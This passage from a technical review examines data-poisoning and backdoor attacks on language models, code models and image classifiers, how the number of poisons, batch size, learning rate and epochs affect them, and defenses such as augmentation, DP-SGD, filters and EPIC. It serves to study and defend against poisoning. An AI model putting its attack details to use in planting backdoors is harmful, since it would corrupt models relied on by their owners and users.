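Each extra poison makes the exponent smaller and brings the success rate closer to 1. The formula gives an 80% success rate at about 32 poisons for $n=1{,}000$ and about 37 for $n=100{,}000$, so the attacker needs about five more poisons when the dataset grows a hundredfold. These counts are well below the measured 50 to 90, so the formula is useful only for describing how weakly the required number of poisons depends on $n$. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

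The experiments are limited as evidence about commercial models because the backdoors were simple, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic fine-tuning after pretraining. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on examples that answered German questions in English, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut it below 30%. Still, the results show that a model's owner cannot treat a tiny poisoning rate as evidence of safety.

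### Twenty poisoned functions among hundreds of thousands

The results are less consistent in a study of models that write short descriptions of computer code. In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three such models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) on Java functions paired with their descriptions. They poisoned a function by inserting a trigger, such as a line of code that never runs, and replacing the description with a fixed sentence claiming that the function safely loads training data. The attack succeeds when the model produces that sentence for a new function containing the trigger.

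With 10,000 training examples, three poisoned functions had almost no effect, while nine gave attack success rates above 80% for most combinations of model and trigger. A poisoning rate of 0.01% failed completely at this size because it meant only one poisoned function. The same rate worked for CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with 200,000 examples, where it meant 20.

Wang and colleagues chose a poisoning budget of 20 functions because half the code repositories in their dataset contribute at least that many, so one poisoned repository could supply them all. Like counting images per website, this bases the budget on what an attacker can realistically plant.

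But 20 poisons did not keep working as the dataset grew. A fixed trigger succeeded more than 70% of the time on CodeT5 and more than 60% on CodeT5+ for datasets of 100,000 to 300,000 examples. On the full training set of 454,451, its success rates fell to 2.2% and 2.9%, and the best rate for any trigger was 14.1%. PLBART resisted all the attacks even at 100,000 examples. The abstract's statement that 20 poisons among 454,451 examples "successfully implants backdoors" is true only if a success rate of 14.1% or less counts as success.

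Some results were also erratic. A trigger that varied slightly from function to function usually succeeded more than half the time, but its success rate fell to 10% on CodeT5 at 250,000 examples and on CodeT5+ at 300,000. Twenty poisons may be close to the minimum these models need, so small differences between training runs could decide the result. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents may have been further above the minimum.

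### How batch size dilutes a poison

Wang and colleagues also varied the batch size. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the success rate averaged over all models and triggers fell from more than 80% at a batch size of 1 to less than 5% at 32. For plain gradient descent, an update with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

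A single poison in the batch contributes one $B$-th of the average gradient. With 10 poisons among 10,000 examples, shuffled at random, one epoch works out as follows:

| Batch size | Updates per epoch | Updates containing a poison, on average | Poison's weight in such an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 32 | 313 | 9.9 | 3% |

The number of poisoned updates barely changes, because two of the ten poisons rarely land in the same batch. Wang and colleagues suggest that a batch size of 2 cuts these updates to between 5 and 10 per epoch, but there would be only 5 if every poison shared a batch with another poison. The fall in success comes from dilution and the much smaller total number of updates.

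That smaller number of updates weakens the evidence. The paper lists one learning rate for all its experiments and includes learning rate among the factors not studied. With the same learning rate, a model trained on batches of 32 changes much less in ten epochs than one trained on single examples, so it learns everything less well, including its ordinary task. PLBART's score for describing clean code, based on overlap with human descriptions, fell from 18.3 to 2.7. It had nearly failed to learn the task, so it is not a useful example of resistance to poisoning. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ kept scores above 17, down from about 19, so undertraining explains less of their result. Many developers raise the learning rate when they use larger batches, which might restore some of the backdoor's strength.

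Souly and colleagues' result on batches is compatible with the code-model result, although it looks like the opposite because their model needed more poisons when each batch contained a higher share of them. In Pythia, denser batches spread the same number of poisons over fewer updates. In the code models, larger batches left the number of poisoned updates nearly unchanged but weakened each one. Both the number of poisoned updates and the strength of each appear to matter, and a poisoning rate measures neither.

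### Epochs

Each additional epoch trains the model on the same poisons again. With five poisons among 10,000 functions, average attack success rates on CodeT5 and PLBART were below 0.01% for the first three epochs, and the attacks began to work after that. At a poisoning rate of 5%, success rates exceeded 99% after one epoch.

More epochs did not always help the attacker. CodeT5+ with the fixed trigger reached more than 90% after epoch 4, then declined steadily to about 25% by epoch 10. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model memorizes the five poisoned functions whole and stops reacting to the trigger in new code, but they did not test that explanation. Whatever the cause, the same poisons can produce very different results depending on when training stops.

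### Learning rate and the order of training

Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples. The attack needed 90 poisons to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. This change in learning rate affected the required count more than a hundredfold change in dataset size did. The result agrees with the effect of learning rate in *Localize-and-Detect*.

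A higher learning rate makes each poisoned update larger, but it also enlarges the later clean updates, which can erase a backdoor, so the timing of the poisons matters. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisons at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the success rate to nearly zero. When they placed them all at the end, 100 or more poisons worked well at a constant learning rate, but the poisons had much less effect when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the model was making only tiny updates by then. Random mixing gave the most reliable attacks and is also the most plausible case, since someone who plants text on the web does not control when a model will see it.

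Federated learning separates the two effects of the learning rate. Many participants, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a central server averages their updates. An attacker who controls some clients can therefore use a different learning rate from the honest clients.

In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Lachnit and Karame (2025) noticed that in experiments with a strong attack called A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When they used a constant rate instead, backdoor accuracy after the attack ended was about 42% lower, and it stayed above 50% for up to 79% less time. Accuracy on the model's ordinary task was also up to 9.7% lower.

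The original schedule favored the attacker because honest clients making small updates are slow to overwrite a backdoor. Lachnit and Karame tuned the honest clients' settings more carefully and cut the backdoor's lifespan by up to 98.6% without any dedicated defense, though ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 points. They also found that most of the 15 papers they reviewed on these attacks gave little justification for the honest clients' settings, while the attackers' settings varied much more.

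### Backdoor learning curves and model complexity

All these experiments compare finished models. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, instead measured how quickly a model takes up a backdoor as the poisons gain influence. They gave the loss on the poisons an adjustable weight $\beta$ and found the model weights that solve

$$w^*(\beta)\in\arg\min_w\;L(D,w)+\beta\,L(P,w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

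Here $D$ is the clean training data and $P$ the poisons. The last term is a regularizer that penalizes large weights, so a higher $\lambda$ keeps the model simpler. At $\beta=0$ the poisons have no effect, and at $\beta=1$ they count in full. The backdoor learning curve plots the model's loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's label, as $\beta$ rises. If the curve drops steeply at the start, the model learns the backdoor easily.

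The curves dropped faster with more poisons, larger or more visible triggers, and weaker regularization. For simple classifiers, Cinà and colleagues found settings that kept accuracy on clean images high while the backdoor mostly failed. Their explanation is that a model must become more complex to fit the backdoor as well as its ordinary task, and strong regularization prevents that. Larger or more visible triggers narrowed the range of these settings.

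They also fine-tuned two pretrained networks on ten classes of photographs. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that received the attacker's label.

| Network and training length | 5% of images poisoned | 15% of images poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 epochs | 41.6 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 52.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50, 10 epochs | 72.0 | 94.4 |
| ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 80.7 | 95.1 |

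At a 5% poisoning rate, the larger network was about 30 points more vulnerable, and 40 extra epochs added about 10 points. At 15%, both differences nearly disappeared because the attack succeeded almost everywhere. Someone who tested only the higher rate could conclude that architecture and training length hardly matter. The larger network also classified clean images slightly better in every comparison, so it may simply have learned everything faster.

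Cinà and colleagues propose using the initial steepness of the curve, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, to choose safer settings without training a poisoned model for each one. For the simple classifiers, this measure agreed well with actual attack results. It was less informative for the two networks, where every value lay between 0.90 and 1.00. One ResNet-18 that scored 0.928 misclassified 53% of triggered images, while another that scored 0.919 misclassified 88%.

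### Whether the results apply to clean-label poisons

The experiments on language models, code models and backdoor learning curves all used the equivalent of dirty-label poisons, in which the attacker pairs the trigger directly with a wrong output. Lachnit and Karame's attackers had even more power because they controlled how their own clients trained. Clean-label attackers can neither pair the trigger directly with a wrong output nor control training.

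This difference probably affects how much clean data weakens an attack. If a trigger never appears in clean data, no clean example trains the model against linking it to the attacker's output. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Triggers built around words that appeared in fewer training functions tended to be stronger, though the correlation was weak. Attacks using symbols absent from the data had above-average success in 17 of 18 tests.

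A targeted clean-label attack has no such protection. Each clean image that resembles the target and carries its true label works against the attack, and a larger dataset contains more such images. CP's fall from 100% to 26%, despite a hundred times as many poisons, is therefore expected. Clean-label backdoors are an intermediate case. Clean images do not contain their trigger, but because each poison is correctly labeled, training pushes the network less strongly to learn the trigger. CLBD failed with 200 poisons in a setup where 500 worked, which suggests that such attacks can need many more poisons than dirty-label ones.

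Batch size and learning rate may also have less effect on clean-label attacks such as MetaPoison, perhaps because MetaPoison does not fit its poisons to a single trained network.

A direct test would keep the number of clean-label poisons fixed and add only clean images. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the number of poisons at a fixed dataset size, and the dataset size at a fixed share of poisons, but did not run this test. The closest comparison is in their FC results, where 50 poisons succeeded 63% of the time among 5,000 images and 92% of the time among 50,000. This is only weak evidence that extra clean data doesn't hurt the attack. The 92% comes from the baseline experiment, whose settings do not seem to match those of the dataset-size experiment, and the larger dataset also gave the victim ten times as many updates in the same number of epochs.

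## Strong augmentation and other training-time defenses against clean-label poisons

If random flips and crops can weaken an attack, stronger augmentation might work as a deliberate defense. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, mainly with mixup and CutMix, which practitioners already use to improve accuracy. Other defenses add noise or drop suspicious examples during training.

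### What mixup and CutMix do to a poison

Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of images. For $k$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, written as lists of class probabilities, the victim trains on

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i ,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are positive and sum to 1. Suppose an attacker has raised one pixel of a dog image from 120 to 128, the most that a bound of 8/255 allows. Mixup averages the image equally with a ship image whose pixel in the same place is 60. The mixed pixel is 94, where a clean dog image would have given 90, so the attacker's change has shrunk from 8 levels to 4. The label becomes half "dog" and half "ship". With four images in the mixture, the change shrinks to 2 levels.

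The perturbation does not disappear, however. If the victim draws as many mixtures as there are images, each poison appears in $k$ of them on average, at about $1/k$ of its strength. Mixup probably helps instead by teaching the network to change its prediction gradually between one image and another. This leaves less room for a targeted attack, which needs the network to assign the wrong class to a small region around the target.

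CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. Borgnia and colleagues draw $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1, make each side of the rectangle $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the corresponding side of the image, and centre it at a random point. At $\lambda=0.75$ on a 32×32 image, the rectangle is 16×16, and the image underneath contributes 75% of the label.

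The rectangle reaches the right edge only if its centre lies within half its width of that edge, which has probability $\sqrt{1-\lambda}/2$. The same goes for the bottom edge, so the rectangle covers the lower right corner with probability $(1-\lambda)/4$. This probability is 1 in 16 at $\lambda=0.75$ and 1 in 8 averaged over all $\lambda$, so a small corner patch survives about seven times out of eight. If the attacker puts a 4×4 patch at a random position instead, the rectangle covers all of it about one time in four.

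CutMix leaves most patches in place when the poisoned image receives the rectangle. It disrupts the attack more when the poisoned image supplies the rectangle, because the rectangle contains the complete patch only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the network trains on a piece of a poisoned-class image that has part of the class label but no complete patch, so it has to learn what the class looks like.

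### A patch backdoor and the nine-point accuracy gain

Borgnia and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adding 4×4 patches to images of one randomly chosen class, leaving the labels correct. They then put the patch on test images of another class and counted how many the model assigned to the poisoned class, averaging over four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, reports the same test over 20 runs, with a random patch position for each image. The table gives the results as percentages, and its clean accuracy figures come from the 20 runs.

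| Victim's augmentation | Success, whole class patched (4 runs) | Same (20 runs) | Clean accuracy | Success, 10% of class patched (4 runs) | Same (20 runs) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 98.3 | 85.0 | 57 | 45.6 | 94.3 |
| mixup | 100 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 42 | 23.9 | 94.4 |
| CutMix | 36 | 14.1 | 94.2 | 23 | 7.0 | 95.1 |

CutMix was the better defense in both versions, but the attack's success rate against it was two to three times higher in the four-run test. Mixup gave no protection when the attacker had patched the whole class, because every mixture that included an image from that class also included a faded copy of the patch.

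The 2020 abstract reports that CutMix reduced the attack's success while raising accuracy by 9 percentage points. That gain, from 85% to 94%, comes from the extreme version of the attack, in which every training image of a class carries the patch. The network can then recognize the class by the patch alone, so it learns little about the object and fails on ordinary test images of that class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal-sized classes, so a network that misses one entire class and is 94% accurate on the other nine would score about 85%, which matches the undefended result.

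CutMix raised accuracy by repairing the attack's damage, and the gain was less than a point when only 10% of the class was patched. An attack that makes a model fail on one class is also easy to catch, because an owner who checks per-class accuracy would notice.

### Augmentation against Witches' Brew

Borgnia and colleagues also ran a more demanding, targeted test. They used Witches' Brew with a 1% poison budget and a perturbation bound of 16/255 against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and drew a new target and a new attacker's label for each of 20 runs. The baseline victim already used random flips and crops. They also tested an adaptive attacker, who trains the crafting network with the same augmentation as the victim.

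The results also include two other augmentations. Cutout blacks out a random patch of each image, and MaxUp makes several augmented copies of an image, here four cutouts, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The comparison also includes differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), which limits the length of the gradient and adds random noise to it to reduce the influence of a few images on the weights. All figures are percentages.

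| Victim's training | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 |
| mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.50 |
| mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.45 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.05 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77 | 86 | 91.33 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1 | 40 | 81.62 |

The title's claim of no accuracy trade-off fits only the milder augmentations. Mixup of two images, CutMix and cutout lowered accuracy by about half a point, but an adaptive attacker still succeeded 60% to 81% of the time. The two augmentations that cut the ordinary attack's success rate to 5% lowered accuracy by about 5 and 6 points. That is still less than DP-SGD, which lost more than 10 points to reach a similar rate.

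CutMix was the best defense against the patch but the worst of the augmentations against the ordinary Witches' Brew attack. Oddly, the adaptive attacker, who knew about CutMix, did worse than the one who did not. An attacker can always choose the ordinary attack, so the relevant figure for CutMix is that attack's 75% success rate. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 10 points, so the 15-point drop from 90% could be chance.

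Some of the percentages cannot come from 20 yes-or-no trials, which can only produce multiples of 5%. The extended paper reports adaptive rates of 72.73% for mixup and 81.25% for cutout, which match 8 successes in 11 trials and 13 in 16. Some results are probably based on fewer runs than the paper states.

The adaptive attack was also limited, since Borgnia and colleagues describe changing only how the attacker trains the crafting network. An attacker who also applied mixup to the poisons at every crafting step, as Witches' Brew does with flips and crops, might recover more of the attack's success than in these tests.

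### Noise, privacy and DP-InstaHide

Geiping and colleagues had already tested gradient noise against their own attack and wrote that strong differential privacy was the only existing defense that could partly reduce its effect. Pushing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the victim model's accuracy by more than 20 points. The attacker could recover by adding the same kind of noise to the poison gradients while crafting the poisons.

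All these tests limit the gradient of a whole batch, while standard DP-SGD limits the gradient of each example. Borgnia and colleagues explain that they could not use the standard version because ResNet-18 has batch normalization layers. The noise is therefore a practical defense without DP-SGD's formal guarantee, since a single image may still dominate its batch's gradient.

DP-InstaHide tries to get the guarantee from the images instead. The victim averages $k$ images with equal weights and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to every pixel. (An earlier scheme called InstaHide used random masks instead of noise, and other researchers broke it.) Differential privacy requires that changing one training example should hardly change the probability of any outcome. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $U$,

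$$\mathbb{P}[\mathcal{M}(D)\in U]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{P}[\mathcal{M}(D')\in U]+\delta .$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the random procedure, and $\varepsilon$ is a privacy level unrelated to the perturbation bound. Smaller values give more privacy. Borgnia and colleagues prove that their procedure satisfies this with $\delta=0$ and

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{T}{k\sigma},$$

where $T$ is the number of mixtures and $\sigma$ the noise scale, with images rescaled so that no two are more than distance 1 apart. At a given noise level, mixing twice as many images halves this upper limit.

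The guarantee is very weak against an attack with hundreds of poisons. Under an earlier theorem that the paper cites, an attacker who changes $l$ images cannot reduce the attack's expected cost (how far the model is from the attacker's goal) below $e^{-l\varepsilon}$ times its value on clean data. With 500 poisons and a privacy level of $\varepsilon=1$, that factor is $e^{-500}$, so the theorem rules out practically nothing. Borgnia and colleagues note that such defenses work better in practice than the theory guarantees, and suggest that the theory describes a worst case that rarely occurs.

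Adding noise of scale 16/255 to MaxUp stopped the adaptive Witches' Brew attack completely, though the paper shows the loss of accuracy only in a plot. On ImageNet, mixup of two images reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 50%, and mixup of four reduced it to 30%. Each ImageNet figure comes from ten trials.

The extended paper also tested the augmentations, without noise, on the four older clean-label attacks, with 20 trials each. The table shows attack success rates in percent under the augmentations and under two filters described in the next part.

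| Attack | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 80 | 70 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| CP | 95 | 90 | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| HTBD | 60 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| CLBD | 65 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 15 |

FC's poisons are easy to disturb because the attacker crafts each one independently. CP's poisons surround the target as a group, and at least about half of the CP attacks still worked under each augmentation.

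The paper's comparison of DP-SGD with four-image mixup is unfair to DP-SGD. It gives attack success rates of 86.25% under DP-SGD and 5% under mixup, but the mixup figure is for the ordinary attack, while the DP-SGD figure appears to be for the adaptive attack. The 2020 paper rounds that adaptive result to 86% and reports 77% for the ordinary attack. Against adaptive attacks, the success rates would be 86% under DP-SGD and 55% under mixup.

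### Why outlier filters fail when training starts from scratch

Filters are designed to find the poisons and remove or relabel them. Deep k-NN compares each image's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. Spectral signatures removes the images whose features are most extreme along the direction of greatest variation. Activation clustering splits the features into clusters, on the assumption that poisons group together.

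These assumptions suit attacks on a frozen feature extractor. A feature-collision poison is labelled "dog" but lies among fish in feature space, so its neighbours have a different label. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) describes Deep k-NN and a filter based on distance from the class centre as effective against poisons in transfer learning, and *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) notes that Deep k-NN is a common baseline in that setting.

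Gradient matching does not require poisons to be near the target in feature space. When the victim trains from scratch, the network also learns its features from the poisoned data, in which the poisons are correctly labelled, so it can place them with the rest of their class. A filter that looks for images whose neighbours belong to another class would then miss them.

Geiping and colleagues tested an outlier filter against 2,000 poisons, or 4% of CIFAR-10, at a perturbation bound of 16. When the filter removed 500 images, it caught 248 poisons on average, compared with 200 expected from random removal. When it removed 1,000 images, it caught 467, compared with 400. More than 1,500 poisons remained, three times as many as the attack normally needs to succeed.

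In the DP-InstaHide paper, the attack's success rate was 90% with Deep k-NN and 95% with spectral signatures, so neither did better than no defense. Activation clustering reduced the success rate to 30%.

The 2022 paper that proposed the next defense reported a better result for one of these filters, spectral signatures, which cut the same attack's success rate from 45% to 10%. In that test, the attack had a perturbation bound of 8 instead of 16, and the victim models trained for 200 epochs instead of 40. Attack strength and training length can therefore determine whether the filter looks useless or fairly good.

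### Dropping isolated examples during training

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, start from the observation that a few poisons cause most of an attack's effect. They searched for the smallest group of poisons that made an attack succeed. This group was about 8% of the 500 poisons for gradient matching with training from scratch, but about 90% for Bullseye Polytope (BP) in transfer learning, probably because matching a frozen network's features is much easier than matching the gradient of a whole network.

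They found that the effective poisons become isolated during training. Each one's gradient moves away from its own class towards the target's gradient, but from a different starting point, so the poisons do not resemble each other either. Their defense, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), works as follows:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are examples whose gradients best represent the others. The set is 10% to 30% of the data.
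3. Assign every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient, and drop each medoid that has no example but itself.
4. Continue training, and repeat the selection every few epochs.

EPIC compares only the gradients with respect to the input of the last layer, to save time. The number in a name such as EPIC-0.1 is the share of examples chosen as medoids. The from-scratch experiments used the 100 public sets of Witches' Brew poisons from the 2021 benchmark, with a poison budget of 1%, a perturbation bound of 8 and ResNet-18 victims. The table gives percentages.

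| Defense | Success, 40 epochs | Clean accuracy | Success, 200 epochs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 92.48 | 45 | 94.95 |
| Deep k-NN | 21 | 91.86 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 17 | 90.13 | 10 | 92.99 |
| Activation clustering | 9 | 84.20 | 11 | 90.88 |
| DP-SGD | 2 | 70.34 | 2 | 80.71 |
| EPIC-0.1 | 2.7 | 90.92 | 2.3 | 92.50 |
| EPIC-0.2 | 1.3 | 88.95 | 1.0 | 89.71 |
| EPIC-0.3 | 1.0 | 87.03 | 0.7 | 87.05 |

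EPIC-0.1 offers the best balance here, though it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points in the full 200 epochs. In another defense, adversarial poisoning, the victim crafts its own poisons during training and trains the model to resist them. At 40 epochs, this defense was slightly more accurate than EPIC-0.1 for the same protection. It took about two hours per model, compared with about 20 minutes for EPIC.

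In the undefended rows, the same poisons succeeded 25% of the time after 40 epochs and 45% after 200, so a defense that looks adequate in a short test may face a stronger attack in a full training run. With a bound of 16, the undefended attack succeeded 90% of the time after only 40 epochs, on 20 sets of poisons. Since shorter training tends to lower success, the looser bound is the likely reason why Witches' Brew scores about twice as high in its own paper as in the benchmark.

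In transfer learning, EPIC reduced the success rate of BP from 86% to 1% and of FC from 40% to 0%, with no loss of accuracy. It also cut BP's success rate from 80% to 0% when the victim retrained every layer of the pretrained network. Without a defense, the transfer-learning victims were about 95% accurate, which suggests that their frozen features came from CIFAR-10 itself. Training a last layer on such features takes few examples, so dropping some does not reduce accuracy. Dropping examples might reduce accuracy if the features came from a different dataset.

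EPIC's other results came with larger losses in clean accuracy. Against a Sleeper Agent backdoor, EPIC reduced the attack success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.42% to 88.28%.

The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defense, but the from-scratch tests against Witches' Brew used public poisons that other researchers had crafted without EPIC in mind. Yang and colleagues argue that evading EPIC would require poisons whose gradients stay close together throughout training, which would take a lot of computation to craft. They leave one possible way to evade it, choosing better base images, to future work. Their theorem doesn't show whether EPIC withstands an attacker who knows about it, because it only bounds the training loss after examples are dropped.

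### Whether the gains held in later tests

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) compared EPIC with its own defense, which adds noise to training images. EPIC-0.1 reduced an attack's success rate from 83.48% without a defense to about 36%. EPIC-0.2 reduced it to 9.1%, but accuracy fell from 91.56% to 86.21%. These runs used 5 warm-up epochs, while EPIC's designers used 10 for EPIC-0.1 and 20 for EPIC-0.2. The shorter warm-up may have hurt EPIC, since its designers advise a longer one when the set of medoids is larger.

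*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested EPIC on datasets with small subgroups, such as photographs of water birds on land or of blond men. Images from these groups are rare and hard to learn, so they look isolated, as poisons do. As EPIC removed more poisons, it also removed more of these images, and accuracy on the worst-performing group fell by up to 15 points, in one comparison from 55% to 41%. EPIC's original tests could not have shown this drop, because they used datasets with balanced classes and reported only average accuracy.

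Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a harder setting than might occur in practice. For gradient matching, they chose the images to poison from the smallest group, assuming the attacker knows which groups are easiest to learn. They averaged each result over three runs, using networks pretrained on ImageNet.

Some training methods that help small groups by repeating the images a first model gets wrong can also strengthen poisoning attacks. One such method, Just Train Twice, picked out 98% to 100% of the poisons along with the rare images and gave them extra weight. In one case, this kind of amplification raised an attack's success rate from 0% to more than 97%.

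The 2026 evidence comes from Han and colleagues, who were proposing a rival defense and so had an interest in the comparison. They report that, in their backdoor tests, the only other defense with a significantly lower attack success rate discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. They also call Deep k-NN a strong baseline against clean-label attacks, which is hard to reconcile with its failure against gradient matching in the earlier from-scratch tests.

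The later evidence on augmentation is indirect. *ARMOR* (2025) studies unlearnable examples, which are images that their owner has altered so that a model trained on them performs poorly. Augmentation can undo this protection, and *ARMOR* proposes noise designed to survive it. Unlearnable examples have a different goal from targeted attacks, but the paper shows attackers and defenders adapting to augmentation in turn, which the weak adaptive test of 2020 did not fully explore.

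### How much of the benefit belongs to the setup

How much a defense appears to help depends on the undefended victim it is compared with. For the four older attacks, Borgnia and colleagues used the code and settings of Schwarzschild and colleagues. Without a defense, these attacks had success rates of 60% to 95%. Those rates are close to the baselines in the Schwarzschild study, where victims were trained without flips or crops, and far above that study's benchmark scores.

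In the earlier re-run, training with ordinary flips and crops, normalization and SGD left attack success rates of 12% for CP, 11% for HTBD and 1% for CLBD. With CutMix, the rates were 50%, 10% and 15%. Standard training would have protected a victim against these three attacks about as well as CutMix, or better. Only FC did clearly worse against CutMix, with a success rate of 5% compared with 51% under standard training.

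Even FC's result may come more from the small AlexNet victim than from the defense, because FC succeeded only 4% of the time against an undefended ResNet-18. An owner who already trains a ResNet-18 cannot get the 75-point reduction in attack success shown in the table.

The Witches' Brew test gives a fairer estimate because the undefended victim was a ResNet-18 trained with flips and crops, and the attacker had prepared for both. Two-image mixup reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 45%, or to 72% when the attacker knew about the mixup.

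## Backdoor defenses compared across datasets, architectures and poisoning rates

Researchers who design a backdoor defense also choose the conditions for testing it, so published defense results are as hard to compare as published attack results. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in computer security), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem by surveying 183 defense papers and then running a selection of the defenses under common conditions.

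### What 183 defense papers tested

The papers date from 2018 to 2025, and all but two appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is unlikely because they also found that most papers use three datasets.

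About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), which contradicts the introduction's claim that such tests almost never happen. The count does not measure how demanding the tests were. Abad and colleagues give no percentage for clean-label attacks, but they write that defense papers rarely include them and mostly use visible triggers with altered labels.

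Many papers also omit the attack success rate or clean accuracy. Readers need both, because a defense can bring the success rate to zero by making the model useless. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences report an attack success rate, but only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80% report an attack success rate and 39% report clean accuracy.

### The common setup and six of the defenses

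In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training images and also ran the defenses on unpoisoned data.

Four of the five attacks change the labels of the poisoned images. BadNets pastes a fixed patch onto them, Blended overlays a faint second image, WaNet bends the image slightly, and AdvDoor adds a single noise pattern computed to fool a network. The fifth, Narcissus, is clean-label.

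The abstract counts 16 defenses and the main text 15. The full list has 16 names in 15 rows, because two defenses share a row, which may explain the difference. Thirteen of them try to remove a backdoor, prevent it from forming or filter out poisoned images. The other three judge whether a finished model contains a backdoor, so their results are detection rates. These six matter most for the comparison:

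- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) repairs a finished model. The owner fine-tunes a copy on a small set of clean images, then trains the original so that its inner layers respond to the same parts of an image as the copy's.
- PDB, short for "proactive defensive backdoor", has the owner plant a second backdoor during training. The owner adds its trigger to every test image, so that it overrides the attacker's.
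- Trap and Replace steers the backdoor into a small part of the network during training, then replaces that part with one trained on clean images.
- Metasift picks out a subset of the training data that is likely to be clean.
- Spectral Signatures is the filter, already tested against Witches' Brew, that removes images with extreme features.
- I-BAU searches for input changes that make a finished model misclassify, as a trigger would, and trains the model to ignore them.

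Abad and colleagues report more than 3,000 experiments, of which 2,798 finished successfully and took over 170 days of computing time. Testing thirteen defenses on every combination of dataset, network, attack and poisoning rate would take about 3,600 runs, so most combinations probably had one run at most.

Abad and colleagues say in their introduction that their experiments include adaptive attacks, but they ran five published attacks and do not describe tailoring any of them to the defense being tested. The results therefore show little about an attacker who knows which defense is in use.

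### Narcissus and its budget

In Narcissus, the attacker looks for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the crafting model more certain about images of the target class:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

Here $t$ is the target class, $D_t$ a set of its images and $f$ the crafting model. The attacker adds the pattern to some training images of that class and leaves their labels correct. A model trained on them learns to associate the pattern strongly with the class, so it assigns that class to any other image with the pattern added. Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor takes the opposite approach, hiding the object so that the network has to rely on an arbitrary patch.

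A clean-label attacker can only poison images that already belong to the target class, so the size of that class limits the poisoning rate. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, or 1% of the dataset. A 0.5% poisoning rate therefore alters half the class, 1% alters all of it, and 5% is impossible. In ImageNet-1K, each class is about 0.1% of the dataset, which is less than the lowest poisoning rate in the study.

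On CIFAR-100, the results at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1% include Narcissus, but those at 5% and 20% cannot. A defense that struggles against Narcissus may appear to improve as the poisoning rate rises because the average no longer includes the hardest attack.

### Success rates before any defense

An appendix to the study gives each attack's success rate on each network without a defense. The table shows these rates, in percent, averaged over the four networks.

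| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 98 | 81 |
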